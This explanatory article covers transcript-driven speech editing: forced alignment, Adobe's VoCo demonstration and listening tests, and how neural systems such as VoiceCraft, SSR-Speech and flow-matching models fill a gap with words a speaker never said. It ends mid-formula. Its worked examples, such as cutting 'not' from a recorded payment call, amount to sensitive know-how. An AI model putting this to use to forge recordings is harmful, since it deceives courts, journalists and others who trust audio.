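# Transcript-driven speech editing and voice cloning: how the tools work and whether their safeguards stop invented words

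## What is transcript-driven speech editing?

Transcript-driven speech editing is a way to edit recorded speech by editing its transcript. The software transcribes the recording and links each word to the matching audio. Deleting a word from the transcript also deletes it from the audio, and in some editors, typing a new word generates audio of it in the speaker's voice. Adobe showed a prototype called VoCo in 2016, and commercial editors such as Descript now offer the feature.

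The older way to edit speech is to work on the waveform, the jagged line that represents the sound on screen. *TalkLess* (Benharrak, Peng and Pavel, 2025), which presents a tool for shortening recordings, explains that a waveform does not show what anyone is saying, whereas a person can skim a transcript. An editor working on a waveform has to listen closely to find each cut and then place it without clipping a word. Podcasters spend two to seven times the length of a recording on editing it.

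### How a change to the text reaches the sound

A process called forced alignment usually links the text to the sound. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, define it as automatically matching words and phonemes to their times in a recording whose transcript is already known. (A phoneme is one of the basic sounds that tell a language's words apart; "not" has three.) The program only has to find where each word and phoneme occurs, not work out what the speaker said.

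A recorded phone call about missing money might include the sentence "I did not approve the second payment". To find when each word was spoken, a classic aligner uses a pronunciation dictionary and an acoustic model, which is a statistical description of how each phoneme sounds. The dictionary turns the sentence into a string of phonemes. The aligner divides the recording into short frames, typically one every 10 milliseconds, and the acoustic model scores how well each frame fits each phoneme. The aligner then finds the best-scoring path through the phonemes in order and sets a boundary wherever the path passes from one phoneme to the next. These boundaries give the start and end times of each word. "Not" might start at 0.38 seconds and end at 0.58, so if the user deletes "not" from the text, the software can remove exactly that stretch of sound.

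McAuliffe and colleagues report average boundary errors below 15 milliseconds for their Montreal aligner on English, Japanese and Korean, which is small compared with a 200-millisecond word. Telephone audio is harder to align. *Where Words Begin and End* (Zolkepli, 2026) compared aligners' output with boundaries that people had placed by hand, and found that the Montreal aligner was off by an average of 36.5 milliseconds on real landline calls. A new model that Zolkepli trained on human-placed boundaries reduced this to 16.0 milliseconds, so poor phone audio now does little to prevent precise cutting.

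Some widely used aligners do worse even on clean speech because they use a neural speech recognizer that was trained to put letters in the right order, but not to time them. Such a model typically marks each letter on one or two frames and leaves the rest blank. Zolkepli found that with one of these models, the first mark for a word typically falls 33 milliseconds after the word starts, and the last mark ends 26 milliseconds too early. Cutting out "not" at those marks would leave a sliver of the word on either side. People also disagree about word boundaries. Four transcribers of one collection of English conversations placed the same boundaries 26 milliseconds apart on average. Speakers run their words together, so there is often no clean gap between them.

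The newest systems can work without the list of times. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *dots.tts.edit*, describe a model that takes the original recording and a marked-up transcript, in which a tag marks "meeting" for replacement with "concert", and generates the new audio in one pass. They argue that marking the text avoids a problem with timestamps, which can fall in the middle of a word and leave it unclear whether to remove the whole word. Many editors still depend on an aligner, but users hardly notice the difference because they edit the text either way.

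### Five edits to one sentence

Here is what an editor of this kind can do to the sentence from the phone call.

| Edit | What a listener then hears | Where the sound comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | "I did approve the second payment" | The recording |
| Move a phrase from elsewhere | "I did not approve the second payment until the lawyers signed off" | The recording |
| Replace "second" with "first" | "I did not approve the first payment" | Another recording of the speaker, or software |
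| Insert a new clause | "I did not approve the second payment, but I knew about it" | Software |
| Smooth a join | The same words as before smoothing | Software, for a fraction of a second |

Deletion is the crudest of these edits and possibly the most dangerous, because removing one syllable can reverse a sentence's meaning. *SpeechVerifier* (2025), which proposes a method for detecting altered speeches, gives the example of changing "do not" to "do" in a 20-second speech. The edit affects about 0.2 seconds of sound, and the two versions still score more than 99% alike on an ordinary measure of acoustic similarity.

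Deleting a word adds no new words to the recording, and a plain cut in the waveform is enough to do it. Research systems often work instead on a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. *EditSpeech* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) uses one column of the chart for every 12.5 milliseconds, so a 200-millisecond "not" fills 16 columns. The software removes those columns, then uses a program called a vocoder to turn the rest of the spectrogram back into sound.

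Moving a phrase needs no synthetic speech either. Suppose the speaker had said earlier in the call, "We held the press release until the lawyers signed off." Someone copies "until the lawyers signed off" and pastes it after "payment". The "not" is still there, but the speaker now seems to admit to having eventually approved the payment. *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech* (2022) distinguishes this operation, copy-move, from splicing, in which the pasted piece comes from a different recording.

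A current lawsuit concerns a rearrangement of this sort, though professional broadcasters made it. In a documentary shown shortly before the 2024 US election, the BBC joined two passages from Donald Trump's speech of January 6, 2021, one about walking to the Capitol and one about fighting "like hell". The passages came nearly 55 minutes apart, and the edit left out a call for peaceful protest. *BBC calls its portrayal of Trump's Jan. 6 speech 'accurate'* (Klasfeld, 2026) says that the BBC used Trump's own words but changed their order.

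The BBC apologized, and Trump sued for $10 billion. In November 2026 a federal judge let the defamation claim go ahead without deciding whether Trump had proved it. The judge wrote, in a passage quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US judge allows Trump’s $10B defamation lawsuit against BBC to proceed*, that the edit was "not trimming around the edges but creating something different". On December 1 the BBC answered in court that whatever the clip implied was true or substantially true. The two sides still dispute whether the edit, which used no fake audio, misled anyone about the facts.

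Insertion means using the speaker's voice to add or substitute words that the speaker did not say at that point. It includes both replacing a word and adding a clause, which Tan and colleagues treat as one operation. They divide the sentence into three parts, A, B and C, each with its own audio. To replace "second", the software puts new audio in place of B and leaves A and C unchanged. To add a clause, it does the same with an empty B.

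*Detecting the Undetectable* (2025) describes simple cut-and-paste editing, in which the replacement audio comes either from something else the same person said or from a speech synthesizer. One Chinese collection of test fakes used a synthesizer to swap words for their opposites and one name for another. Earlier editors searched a speaker's other recordings for the missing words and were limited by what they could find there. The speaker in the payment call may well have said "first" at some other moment, but nobody can count on finding "but I knew about it".

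Synthesis removes that limit. Text-to-speech software turns written words into spoken audio. A voice clone is a model, or a set of adjustments to a model, that turns any text into speech in a particular person's voice. Voice conversion changes a recording of one person so that it sounds as if another person had spoken the same words. Current editing tools combine text to speech with infilling, which generates a missing stretch of audio to fit both the text and the sound on either side.

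If "not" is cut from "did not approve", the end of "did" runs straight into an "approve" that the speaker pronounced just after a "t", and a listener may hear a click or a lurch. Smoothing regenerates the audio around the cut, without changing the words, to hide the join. The *TalkLess* system gives a speech-editing model the ten seconds around the cut and has it re-create half a word on each side, here the second half of "did" and the first half of "approve". It makes up to five attempts and uses the first transition shorter than 0.6 seconds, or the shortest one if they are all longer.

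Smoothing is harmless on its own because it adds no words, but it can also hide the removal of one. The only synthetic sound in the file is then a fraction of a second, surrounded by words the speaker really said.

### An edited recording is not a generated one

Public worry about fake audio has mostly focused on fully synthetic clips, such as a robocall in a politician's voice, rather than edited recordings. *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the process starts from an existing recording and preserves selected portions of it. In a fully generated clip, the whole signal comes from a model. An edited clip contains both real and altered portions, so neither "real" nor "fake" accurately describes the whole file. In the paper's example, changing one word turns "I won the election" into "I stole the election" and leaves the rest as the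 speaker said it.

The distinction between edited and unedited words is less clear in practice than in the definition. Many neural editors pass the entire recording through a codec, a program that compresses sound and then rebuilds it, so even the words nobody changed are reconstructions. Zhang and colleagues say that whether those words count as altered depends on what the person checking wants to know. They count as altered for someone who needs the original signal, but not for someone who only cares whether the speaker said them.

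They say much the same about the word "fake". The same operation can repair a mispronounced name in a podcast or replace "won" with "stole". Whether an edit is harmful depends on whether the speaker agreed to it, whether the people relying on the recording know about it, and what they trusted the recording to be. None of these can be heard in the recording. This seems right, and it suggests that software can't sort good edits from bad ones by analysing the sound.

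### Who uses it, and where it matters

Most everyday uses are repairs. A podcaster cuts the "ums", a narrator types in a skipped word, or a lecturer corrects a wrong date. Tan and colleagues point out that without such a tool, one small slip can mean re-recording the whole piece to keep the sound consistent.

These repairs tend to be short. In the recordings that *TalkLess* shortened, the synthetic insertions averaged 1.45 words and none was longer than five. Changing "second" to "first" takes only one word, so an insertion's length is a poor way to tell a correction from a fabrication.

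Dubbing uses the same voice technology on a larger scale. A studio with a clone of an actor's voice can use it to speak the script in another language. On film, the actor's face must also match the new words. *Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video* (2019) describes a system that lets a user add, move or delete words in the transcript of a filmed speaker, then redraws the face so that the person appears to speak the new version.

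Voice cloning is hardest to object to when it is for people who are losing their speech. Voice banking is the recording and storing of a voice before illness or surgery takes it, and older methods typically needed several hours of good recordings. Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, tried much shorter recordings with cancer patients awaiting tongue surgery at a hospital in Bengaluru. The patients talked into an iPhone for an average of 41 seconds. Eight of the 34 recordings were too poor to use. The team made clones from the other 26, giving the model only a 10-to-12-second clip of each voice. Three programs that compare voices generally scored a clone about as close to the patient as different parts of the patient's own recording were to each other. The team did not test whether the clones helped anyone communicate after the operation.

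*Banking on My Voice* is a first-person account of life with motor neurone disease. The disease had already slurred the author's speech by the time they tried the cloning company ElevenLabs in 2025, but a short sample from the years before was enough to recreate the old voice. A clone can therefore be made without any new recording from the voice owner, the person whose voice it is, by anyone who has an old clip.

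This matters because people trust recordings more than typed notes of a conversation. Journalists quote from recordings, companies keep calls to settle disputes, and police and courts use them as evidence. *Point to the Hidden* (2023), a paper on locating splices, notes that forensic analysts often have to verify the integrity of recordings for court cases, and that saving a doctored file as an MP3 can weaken the traces they look for. In the payment call, a colleague who knows the speaker well could listen to the edited version and honestly swear that it is the speaker's voice, because all but a fraction of a second of it is.

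## What did Adobe's VoCo do, and what became of it?

Adobe presented VoCo on stage in November 2016. Research tools already let users cut, copy and paste recorded words through the transcript, but not add a word that was missing from the recording. With VoCo, the user typed the missing word and the software assembled it in the speaker's voice. Adobe never released VoCo as a product, but its developers published the method and ran listening tests.

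### The demonstration

Zeyu Jin, a Princeton doctoral student and Adobe intern, demonstrated VoCo in San Diego at Adobe MAX, the company's annual conference. He presented it at Sneaks, a session where Adobe's researchers show experiments that may never become products. The comedian Jordan Peele co-hosted, and Jin edited a recording of Peele's comedy partner, Keegan-Michael Key. Radiolab's *Breaking News* (2019), a radio episode about faked audio and video, plays long extracts from the demonstration. In the unedited recording, Key describes hearing about an Emmy nomination, jumping on the bed and kissing "my dogs and my wife in that order".

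Jin first copied "wife" and pasted it ahead of "dogs", so that Key said he kissed his wife first. Then he typed "Jordan", a name Key had not said in the clip, and the audience heard Key say "And I kissed Jordan and my dogs". Finally, he replaced the mention of the dogs with "three times". Peele jumped out of his chair and called Jin a witch and a demon.

Jin said that VoCo needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech. Durin Gleaves, Adobe's product manager for audio, told Radiolab that 40 minutes gave the best results, because an English speaker will probably make almost every sound in the language in that time. Gleaves wanted VoCo for film and television dialogue. If an actor said "shoe" while pointing at a boot, an editor could type "boot" instead of calling the actor back to a studio where the microphone and the room would sound different.

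On stage, Peele raised the concern that the technology could get into the wrong hands. According to Archer News' *"Magic" voice editor stirs concern over possible voice fraud & trickery*, Jin told the audience not to worry, because the team had researched ways to prevent forgery. "Think about watermarking and detection," he said, adding that they were working harder on making the edits detectable. He had been less reassuring at a press preview. In ITBusiness.ca's *Future Adobe products could let you put words into someone’s mouth*, he said he hoped people would have "the personal constraint of not using it in a bad way", and that if they didn't, Adobe would have to find a way to protect the feature and detect its use. TechRadar's *Adobe has created Photoshop for your voice (sort of)* reported that Adobe was already working on watermarking and detection software.

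These were promises about work in progress. The paper that Jin and his co-authors published the following July describes neither a watermark nor a detector. Its stated goal for future work is to synthesize words that people will rarely or never recognize as edited. That goal doesn't rule out such safeguards, since software might detect edits that listeners miss.

The press reacted with alarm. The Next Web's *Adobe's upcoming audio tool lets you synthesize speech in anyone's voice* (2016) told readers to expect "a whole new universe of scams and conspiracy theories", and The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) asked whether a recorded voice would still count as evidence. The BBC interviewed Eddy Borges Rey, a lecturer in media and technology at the University of Stirling. ChannelNews' *First There Was Photoshop, Now Adobe has VoiceShop* quotes him accusing Adobe's programmers of being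 swept up in the excitement and ignoring the ethics. He said that Adobe's image software had already made life harder for lawyers and journalists who rely on digital media as evidence. PrincetonInfo's *Say Again?* reports that the video of the demonstration had more than a million YouTube views within about a year.

Matt Lewis of the security company NCC Group was less worried. He told Archer News that collecting 20 minutes of speech without the victim's knowledge would be difficult but not impossible. He also thought that a bank's voice-recognition system might detect differences in the digital signal that a person would not hear. Nick Bilton, a *Vanity Fair* journalist who spoke to Radiolab, worried that people could dismiss real recordings as fake. In the 2005 *Access Hollywood* tape, Donald Trump talks about grabbing women but stays out of sight until near the end. Bilton said Trump would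 have called the audio fake if VoCo had been available when the tape came out.

### How VoCo built a word

VoCo found small pieces of the speaker's existing recordings and joined them so well that they passed for a new word. Jin, Mysore and colleagues (2017) explain the procedure in *VoCo*. Many people who saw the demonstration assumed that a neural network was producing the speech, but Jin told fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* that it was "not based on deep learning".

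VoCo first runs forced alignment on the recording and its transcript. It then chooses a text-to-speech voice as a guide to how the new word should sound. Generic voices can pronounce almost any word but don't sound like the speaker, so VoCo synthesizes a few of the speaker's own sentences in a range of these voices and picks the one closest to the speaker. It compares them using mel-cepstral distortion, a measure of how much two sounds differ in frequency content.

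VoCo next generates a reading of the speaker's transcript in the chosen generic voice. It lines up the two readings in slices of 25 milliseconds to build a voice converter, which matches the speaker's sounds to those of the generic voice. Earlier voice converters often needed two people to record the same sentences. VoCo generates the second reading with software, so an existing recording of the speaker is enough.

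When a user types a word, the generic voice says it, and VoCo searches the speaker's recordings for pieces that sound similar. A phoneme sounds different depending on its neighbors, so VoCo looks for triphones, meaning a phoneme together with the one before it and the one after it. The vowel in "not", for example, should ideally come from a recording of the same vowel between an "n" and a "t". If a dictionary lists two pronunciations of a word, as it may for "this", VoCo accepts either. It also accepts a different sound if the speaker's accent regularly substitutes it for the generic voice's. If VoCo can't match all three phonemes, it matches two, or the middle one alone. It then discards the candidates that would require more joins than necessary.

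What remains is to decide exactly where each piece should start and stop. Jin and colleagues call this range selection. Suppose that the word has n phonemes. Let qᵢ be the i-th phoneme as the generic voice says it, and let Rᵢ be the piece or pieces of the speaker's recordings that VoCo uses for it. VoCo chooses the pieces that make this total as small as possible:

O = Σ [α·S(qᵢ, Rᵢ) + β·L(qᵢ, Rᵢ)] + Σ Cᵢ + Σ Dᵢ

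The sums run over all the phonemes, except that the last one starts at the second. The terms have these meanings:

- S is the similarity cost, the mel-cepstral distortion between the guide's phoneme and the speaker's.
- L is the duration cost, the logarithm of the ratio between their lengths. It is zero when the lengths match.
- Cᵢ is the cost of a join in the middle of phoneme i. It is zero if the phoneme comes from one piece.
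- Dᵢ is the cost of a join between phoneme i and the one before it. It is zero if the two were already next to each other in the recording.

Both joining costs measure how much the frequency content and pitch differ between the end of one piece and the start of the next. The weights α and β set how much the similarity and duration costs count, and the developers usually got good results with α = 1 and β = 6. S and L are in different units, so these weights don't make duration six times as important as similarity. If a piece lasts twice as long as the guide's phoneme, L is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and multiplying it by β gives about 4.2.

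For example, in the payment call from the previous section, someone wants to change "second" to "first". The speaker never said "first" but did say "confirm" and "worst". VoCo could take the "fir" of "confirm" and the "orst" of "worst", which share a vowel, and join them in the middle of that vowel. The total would then include a similarity cost and a duration cost for each of the word's four phonemes, plus a single joining cost, C₂. Every D would be zero, because the join falls inside a phoneme and all the other neighboring phonemes were already next to each other, in that order, in the recording.

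VoCo uses dynamic programming to choose the cut points, because trying every combination would take far too long. It finds the best way to reach each possible cut point in one phoneme and reuses those results for the next. Finally, it blends the pieces where their waveforms overlap and cross-fades the finished word into the sentence, lowering one sound as it raises the other.

The developers' example changes "sixteen" to "seventeen" in "SIGGRAPH two thousand and sixteen" (SIGGRAPH is a computer graphics conference). VoCo builds the new word from parts of "else", "seventy", "want" and "seen". "Else" ends in the "s" sound that starts "seventeen", "seventy" contains the "even", "want" has a "t" after an "n", as "seventeen" does, and "seen" supplies the final "een".

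VoCo took the "s" from "else", even though "seventy" has one, probably because of the neighboring sounds. The developers give that reason for another word, "purchase". The recordings contained several copies of "purchase", but in all of them the speaker ran the word into the ones around it, and the new sentence needed silence on both sides. VoCo instead took the beginning from "pursue", which followed a silence, the middle from "speeches", and the end from "this", which came before a silence. For "prophet" it found a perfect fit in one piece, the word "profit".

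The formula's first choice is not always the best. VoCo offered three versions of "poison", and the one with the most joins sounded the most natural in its sentence. Jin and colleagues concede that the formula does not match human hearing well, so they ran it many times with different values of α and β and let the user pick from the results. A higher α keeps the word closer to the guide's pitch and tone but makes bad joins more likely. An experienced editor could also move the cuts, redraw the pitch, or say the word into a microphone to show VoCo how to say it.

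Apart from the blending and any manual adjustments, every sound in a VoCo word comes from a recording of the speaker. The generic voice only guides the search, and none of its sound has to end up in the file. VoCo is therefore closer to copy-move editing than to present-day voice cloning, though the pieces it moves are smaller than words.

### What listeners could hear

To test VoCo, Jin and colleagues used four voices, two female and two male, from a collection of recorded sentences. For each voice they gave the software 40 minutes of speech, twice the amount Jin had mentioned on stage. They then picked 44 words from 44 other sentences and replaced each with VoCo's synthetic version of the same word. This left the meaning of the sentences unchanged, so only the sound could make listeners suspicious.

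Listeners on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, first rated the sentences from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). VoCo's automatic edits averaged above 4, while CUTE, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, scored around 3.

In a second, harder test, listeners heard one sentence at a time, knew that a computer might have edited one word, and had to decide whether the recording was original or edited. The researchers kept 391 of 440 batches of answers, discarding those from listeners who made more than one mistake on easy check questions. The table shows how often listeners judged an edited sentence to be original.

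| How the word was made | Female voices | Male voices |
|---|---|---|
| CUTE, the earlier method | 43% | 53% |
| VoCo, fully automatic | 57% | 68% |
| VoCo, after manual refinement | 71% | 76% |

The fair comparison for the 57% is the rate at which listeners called the untouched sentences in the same test original. Jin and colleagues show that rate in a bar chart but don't give the number. Without it, the 57% is hard to interpret, because someone who noticed nothing and guessed at random would still call about half the sentences original. Even a perfect edit would score below 100%, since people listening for tampering also reject some genuine recordings.

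The check questions provide a rough substitute. In the rating test, they consisted of four untouched sentences and four badly edited ones. If the second test used the same mix, a listener had to accept at least three of the four untouched sentences, or 75%, to stay in the study. The refined edits come close to that minimum, and the automatic edits of the female voices fall well short. But the average for genuine recordings may have been much higher than 75%, so these results don't show that even the refined edits were indistinguishable from real speech. The paper's claim that VoCo's output is "often indistinguishable" is slightly overstated.

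The refined words also took skilled work by the developers, who did the choosing and adjusting themselves. Hand editing improved 82 of the 176 words. An ordinary user in a hurry would have got something closer to the automatic result. But few people playing a podcast or a recorded call listen for a doctored word, so a casual audience would probably have missed more than these listeners did.

The more joins a word contained, the less often listeners took it for real, though this effect was weaker with male voices than with female ones. Jin and colleagues suspect that male voices sound noisier and that the noise hides the joins. If they are right, background noise or a bad phone line might also hide the joins in a forged recording, although they did not test this.

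The researchers also compared VoCo with two audio experts, who used their usual software to build four words ("mentioned", "director", "benefit" and "television") out of other speech by the same person. One expert needed 15 to 27 minutes a word and the other 30 to 36, so a patient professional could already fabricate a word without VoCo. VoCo took about a minute to process the recordings and then less than a second for each word, and listeners rated its version higher than both experts' for all four words.

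Everyone in that contest worked from 80 seconds of speech, which the researchers had selected because it contained the right sounds. This makes the 20-minute requirement less reassuring than Lewis thought. VoCo needed a long recording so that it could produce any word a user might type, but a forger who wants one particular word can use a much shorter recording if it contains the right sounds.

### Words, not speeches

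Some coverage overstated what VoCo could do. fxguide wrote that it could create whole new sentences with believable emphasis and rhythm, but the 2017 paper says that it could "only synthesize a word or short phrase". VoCo copied its prosody, the rise and fall and timing of speech, from the generic voice, whose flat delivery could pass in a single word but sounded unnatural in longer phrases. Princeton University's *Technology edits voices like text* says that the researchers were working on longer phrases and entire sentences. Jin told fxguide that he expected the future to lie in neural networks, which later editors use.

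Radiolab ran into the same limit when it tried to make a fake. Its reporter couldn't get VoCo, so he went to CereProc, an Edinburgh speech company that also built words by joining small pieces of recordings. CereProc had made a George W. Bush voice from about six hours of his weekly presidential addresses. Radiolab had it exchange jokes with a synthetic Barack Obama, and the hosts thought the result was terrible. They then changed only some of the words in a real Obama speech and matched it to a manipulated video of his face, and that result spooked them. The video makes the comparison unfair, but it is plausible that a few false words are easier to believe when the rest of the speech is real.

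Limiting VoCo to short phrases protected against deception less than it might seem, because "Jordan" and "three times" were enough to turn Key's joke into a different story.

### Why Adobe did not release it

On November 9, 2016, The Register described VoCo as a research project and "not (yet) a product". David Herman, a freelance audio editor who worked for public radio and podcast companies, asked on Adobe's support forum to become a tester. In the thread, *Beta Testing #VoCo* (Herman, 2016), an Adobe employee called VoCo "still a research prototype" that the company had not yet planned to release in any product. A spokesperson, Kiersten Olsen, told Archer News that VoCo "may or may not be released as a product or product feature". When Radiolab's reporter asked to try it, Gleaves said that Adobe had not shared it with anybody and that he didn't have a copy. That conversation took place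 by September 2017, when a post in the forum thread mentioned Radiolab's experiments.

None of these statements gives Adobe's reason for holding VoCo back, whether danger or anything else, and no later explanation from the company is known.

Other people have suggested reasons. The most persistent was a forum volunteer who posts as SteveG. In the thread *Beta Testing #VoCo*, he wrote in 2019 that it was easy to see why no corporation of Adobe's size would release something that could cause so much misrepresentation. In *Is Adobe VoCo dead ?* (2018), he suspected that Adobe's lawyers would have killed it for fear of liability, and that someone at the company may have worried about a backlash over taking work from voice actors. His evidence was that Adobe had ways to reach him but had never told him he was wrong, which is weak evidence because companies routinely ignore forum speculation.

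PetaPixel's *OpenAI Has Us Asking* (2024) accepts the ethical explanation and praises Adobe for it. Its writer had watched the demonstration and thought VoCo must never be released. The writer says "Adobe agreed" and holds the company up as an example to OpenAI, which had just shown its video generator Sora. The article cites no statement by Adobe that it withheld VoCo for this reason.

Technical limits would explain the known facts about as well. The developers had to fix nearly half of their test words by hand, VoCo couldn't produce a full sentence, and its creator expected a different technology to replace it. A company might well decide not to build a product on that. Adobe hasn't confirmed this explanation either, and it may have had several reasons at once. That VoCo never went on sale is therefore not evidence that Adobe made a decision on principle.

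### Adobe's tools since VoCo

Adobe still works on imitating speakers' voices. Jin is now a senior research scientist at the company, and Adobe Research's *Zeyu Jin* lists "personalized voice generation" among his subjects. The same page describes a tool in Firefly, Adobe's collection of generative AI tools, that translates videos while matching the speaker's voice, tone and cadence. Adobe first showed it in 2023 as an experiment called Project Dub Dub Dub. The tool produces words in the speaker's voice that the speaker never said, though they are supposed to mean the same as the original.

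Firefly can also turn a script into a voiceover. Adobe Research (2025) says this tool, Generate Speech, offers more than 50 voices in 20 languages, with controls for pace, emphasis and emotion. It became broadly available in August 2026, when Adobe (2026) said users could choose between its own speech model and one from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. These preset voices are not useful for inserting a word into a recording of someone else, because the new word would be in a different voice.

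Project Clean Take comes much closer to VoCo. Adobe presented it as a Sneak at MAX in 2025, nine years after Jin's. Creative Bloq's *Adobe just previewed some of the wildest AI tools we’ve ever seen* says the demonstration involved highlighting words in a transcript and changing their inflection or the words themselves. RedShark News reports that one edit turned a spoken "fifth" into "fourth". That is the same kind of change as "second" to "first" in the payment call. Adobe Research's account describes Clean Take as a way to correct mispronunciations, remove noise and refine delivery, and does not mention replacing one correctly spoken word with another.

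Premiere, Adobe's main video editor, has a text-based editing panel and gained new sound tools in September 2026. Adobe's *Generate and create directly in your timeline with new AI-powered innovations* (2026) presents these tools as ways to clean up, separate and refine recorded audio. One gives separate control over the dialogue, music, ambience and effects in a clip. Fstoppers' *Adobe Adds Generative Video, Music, Smarter Audio, and an AI Assistant* lists the additions in detail, including a tool that puts two people who talk over each other on separate tracks and an option to mute the dialogue altogether. An editor can use these to remove what someone said, but the list does not include a way to type a replacement.

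According to Adobe's *Correct transcript* (2025), users of Firefly's video editor can type over words in the transcript that the speech recognizer missed, so that the text matches the spoken dialogue. VoCo instead changed the dialogue to match the text.

Some of Adobe's customers still want what VoCo offered. In November 2025 a Premiere user posted a *Feature Request* (2025) on Adobe's forum for a "Fix Speech" button. An editor would select the wrong word in the transcript, type the right one and click, and the software would generate it in the speaker's voice. The user complained that without the button, editors had to splice the audio by hand or pay for other companies' tools, which already did this instantly.

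## How do current editors produce a word that was never recorded?

VoCo built a new word by joining small pieces of the speaker's old recordings. Current editors generate the word with a neural network that uses the new transcript and the recorded speech on either side of the gap.

Tan and colleagues call the edited part of the speech B, and the parts before and after it A and C. The software has to generate a new B that fits the audio of A and C. If the user is only adding words, B starts out empty. In the payment call, A is "I did not approve the", B changes from "second" to "first", and C is "payment".

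The new "first" has to do more than match the voice. Its pitch must carry on from "the" and lead into "payment", the hiss of the phone line must continue through it, and it must last a plausible time. EditSpeech, the system that Tan and colleagues built in 2021, settled the length with a small calculation. It predicted how long every sound in the edited sentence would last, then corrected for the speaker's pace:

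length of new B = predicted length of new B × (actual length of A and C ÷ predicted length of A and C)

Suppose the software predicts that the new word, "first", will take 0.4 seconds and the rest of the sentence 1.6 seconds. If the speaker took 2 seconds to say the rest, the software lengthens the new word in proportion, to 0.5 seconds.

EditSpeech generated the sound of the word twice, once forward from the audio before it and once backward from the audio after it. It switched from one version to the other at the point where they differed least. This smoothed the joins at both ends, but each version used the audio from only one side. Later systems train a single network to use both sides.

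### Learning from gaps

The training task is called infilling. Developers take a recording and its transcript, hide a stretch of the audio, and train the network to reproduce it from the full transcript and the remaining audio. The hidden audio serves as the right answer, so the recordings need no labels beyond the transcript. *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta model trained this way on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, without labels for speaker, emotion or background noise.

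To restore a hidden word in an unfamiliar voice, the network has to copy the voice, pace and noise of the audio around the gap. With enough training, it can do this from a few seconds of audio, even for speakers who were not in its training data. Researchers call such a system zero-shot.

Editing is almost the same task as filling gaps in training. *VoiceCraft* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes only two differences. The transcript contains the user's changes, and the software chooses the gap by comparing the old and new transcripts instead of at random. The network performs the same operation whether it restores the word "second" after a cough drowned it out or replaces "second" with "first".

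Some earlier infilling models could fill only about a second of speech because they were built on the assumption that the text and surrounding sound allowed a single correct result. That assumption is reasonable for a syllable or two but fails for a clause like "but I knew about it", which the speaker could have said in many ways. Newer models generate one of the possible readings, either by picking codec tokens in sequence or by turning random noise into speech.

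### Predicting codec tokens

VoiceCraft uses a codec that divides a recording into 50 frames a second and describes each frame with four tokens. Each token stands for one entry in a list of 2,048. The first token gives a rough version of the sound, and each later token corrects the error left by the one before. A half-second word therefore takes 25 frames, or 100 tokens.

A language model then predicts the missing tokens in order, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. A model working from left to right would reach the gap before processing what follows, so VoiceCraft rearranges the sequence. It leaves a marker where B was and moves B to the end, so the model processes A and C before generating B. The software puts the new tokens back at the marker, and the codec turns the whole sequence into sound.

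VoiceCraft also regenerates a small margin on each side of the gap so that the new word runs naturally into its neighbors. The model sometimes gets stuck in a loop and drags out a sound or leaves a long silence. To work around this, Peng and colleagues ran each edit ten times with margins from 0.05 to 0.14 seconds, discarded the four longest results and picked one of the other six at random.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SSR-Speech*, found a neater remedy. At every fifth step their model calculates the probability of each possible token twice, once with the real transcript and once with a random string of phonemes. It then draws the next token from this combination:

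1.5 × P(token, given the real text) − 0.5 × P(token, given random text)

A token of the word with a probability of 0.3 under the real text and 0.1 under the random text rises to 0.4. A silence with a probability of 0.4 under both stays at 0.4, so the token becomes as likely as the silence.

The usual measure of success is the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong when it transcribes the edited audio. On RealEdit, Peng and colleagues' set of 310 edits to audiobooks, YouTube videos and podcasts, SSR-Speech scored 4.8% and VoiceCraft 6.9% in a single run. VoiceCraft's ten-run procedure lowered its score to 5.4%. SSR-Speech also gives its decoder the original waveform of the unedited parts, which keeps them closer to the recording than a codec's reconstruction would be.

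### Turning noise into speech

Flow matching generates every frame of the gap at once. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *F5-TTS*, set out the mathematics for a widely used open model. Let x₁ be the frames of a real recording, and let x₀ be a block of random noise of the same size. For any t between 0 and 1, mix the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recording. As t rises, every number in the block moves in a straight line at constant speed, and its total movement is x₁ − x₀. Developers train a network v to predict that movement from the mixture, the value of t and a condition c, which consists of the transcript and the audio outside the gap. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

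Loss = E ‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

The E stands for the average over many recordings, noise samples and values of t. Suppose one number in the recording is 1.0 and the matching number in the noise is −0.4. The correct movement is 1.4, and the mixture a quarter of the way from noise to recording is −0.05. If the network is given −0.05 and predicts 1.2, it is off by 0.2, and the square of that error adds 0.04 to the loss.

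When a user types a new word, there is no recording of it to serve as the target x₁. The software fills the gap with fresh noise, uses the network to predict which direction to move, takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process. A single large step wouldn't work, because pure noise fits every reading of "first", so the network's best initial prediction is an average of them all. As the frames take shape, they fit fewer readings, and the predictions settle on one that depends on the starting noise.

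Chen and colleagues believe that the early steps determine the outline of the speech, including which sound goes where, and that the later steps fill in detail, so they make the early steps smaller. In one 32-step version that Descript's researchers use, the first step covers about 0.1% of the path and the last about 5%.

In models of this type, the block that moves from noise to speech also covers the known audio on either side of the gap, and the software discards that part at the end. Zadorozhnyy, Goksen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* that this part can drift from its proper path during these steps and disturb the new speech as it forms. The proper path is easy to calculate because the known audio and its starting noise are both available for the mixing formula. Their method, which builds on this calculation,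 made the speech clearer and closer to the speaker's voice in the models they tested, without running the network more often.

### Guidance from the text and from the surrounding sound

A network may follow its condition too loosely and mumble the word or drift away from the voice. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the condition's influence. During training, Chen and colleagues withhold the surrounding audio 30% of the time and withhold both audio and text 20% of the time, so the network also learns to predict without them. At each step of generation, the software runs it with and without the condition and exaggerates the difference:

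v = v₀ + w·(v_c − v₀)

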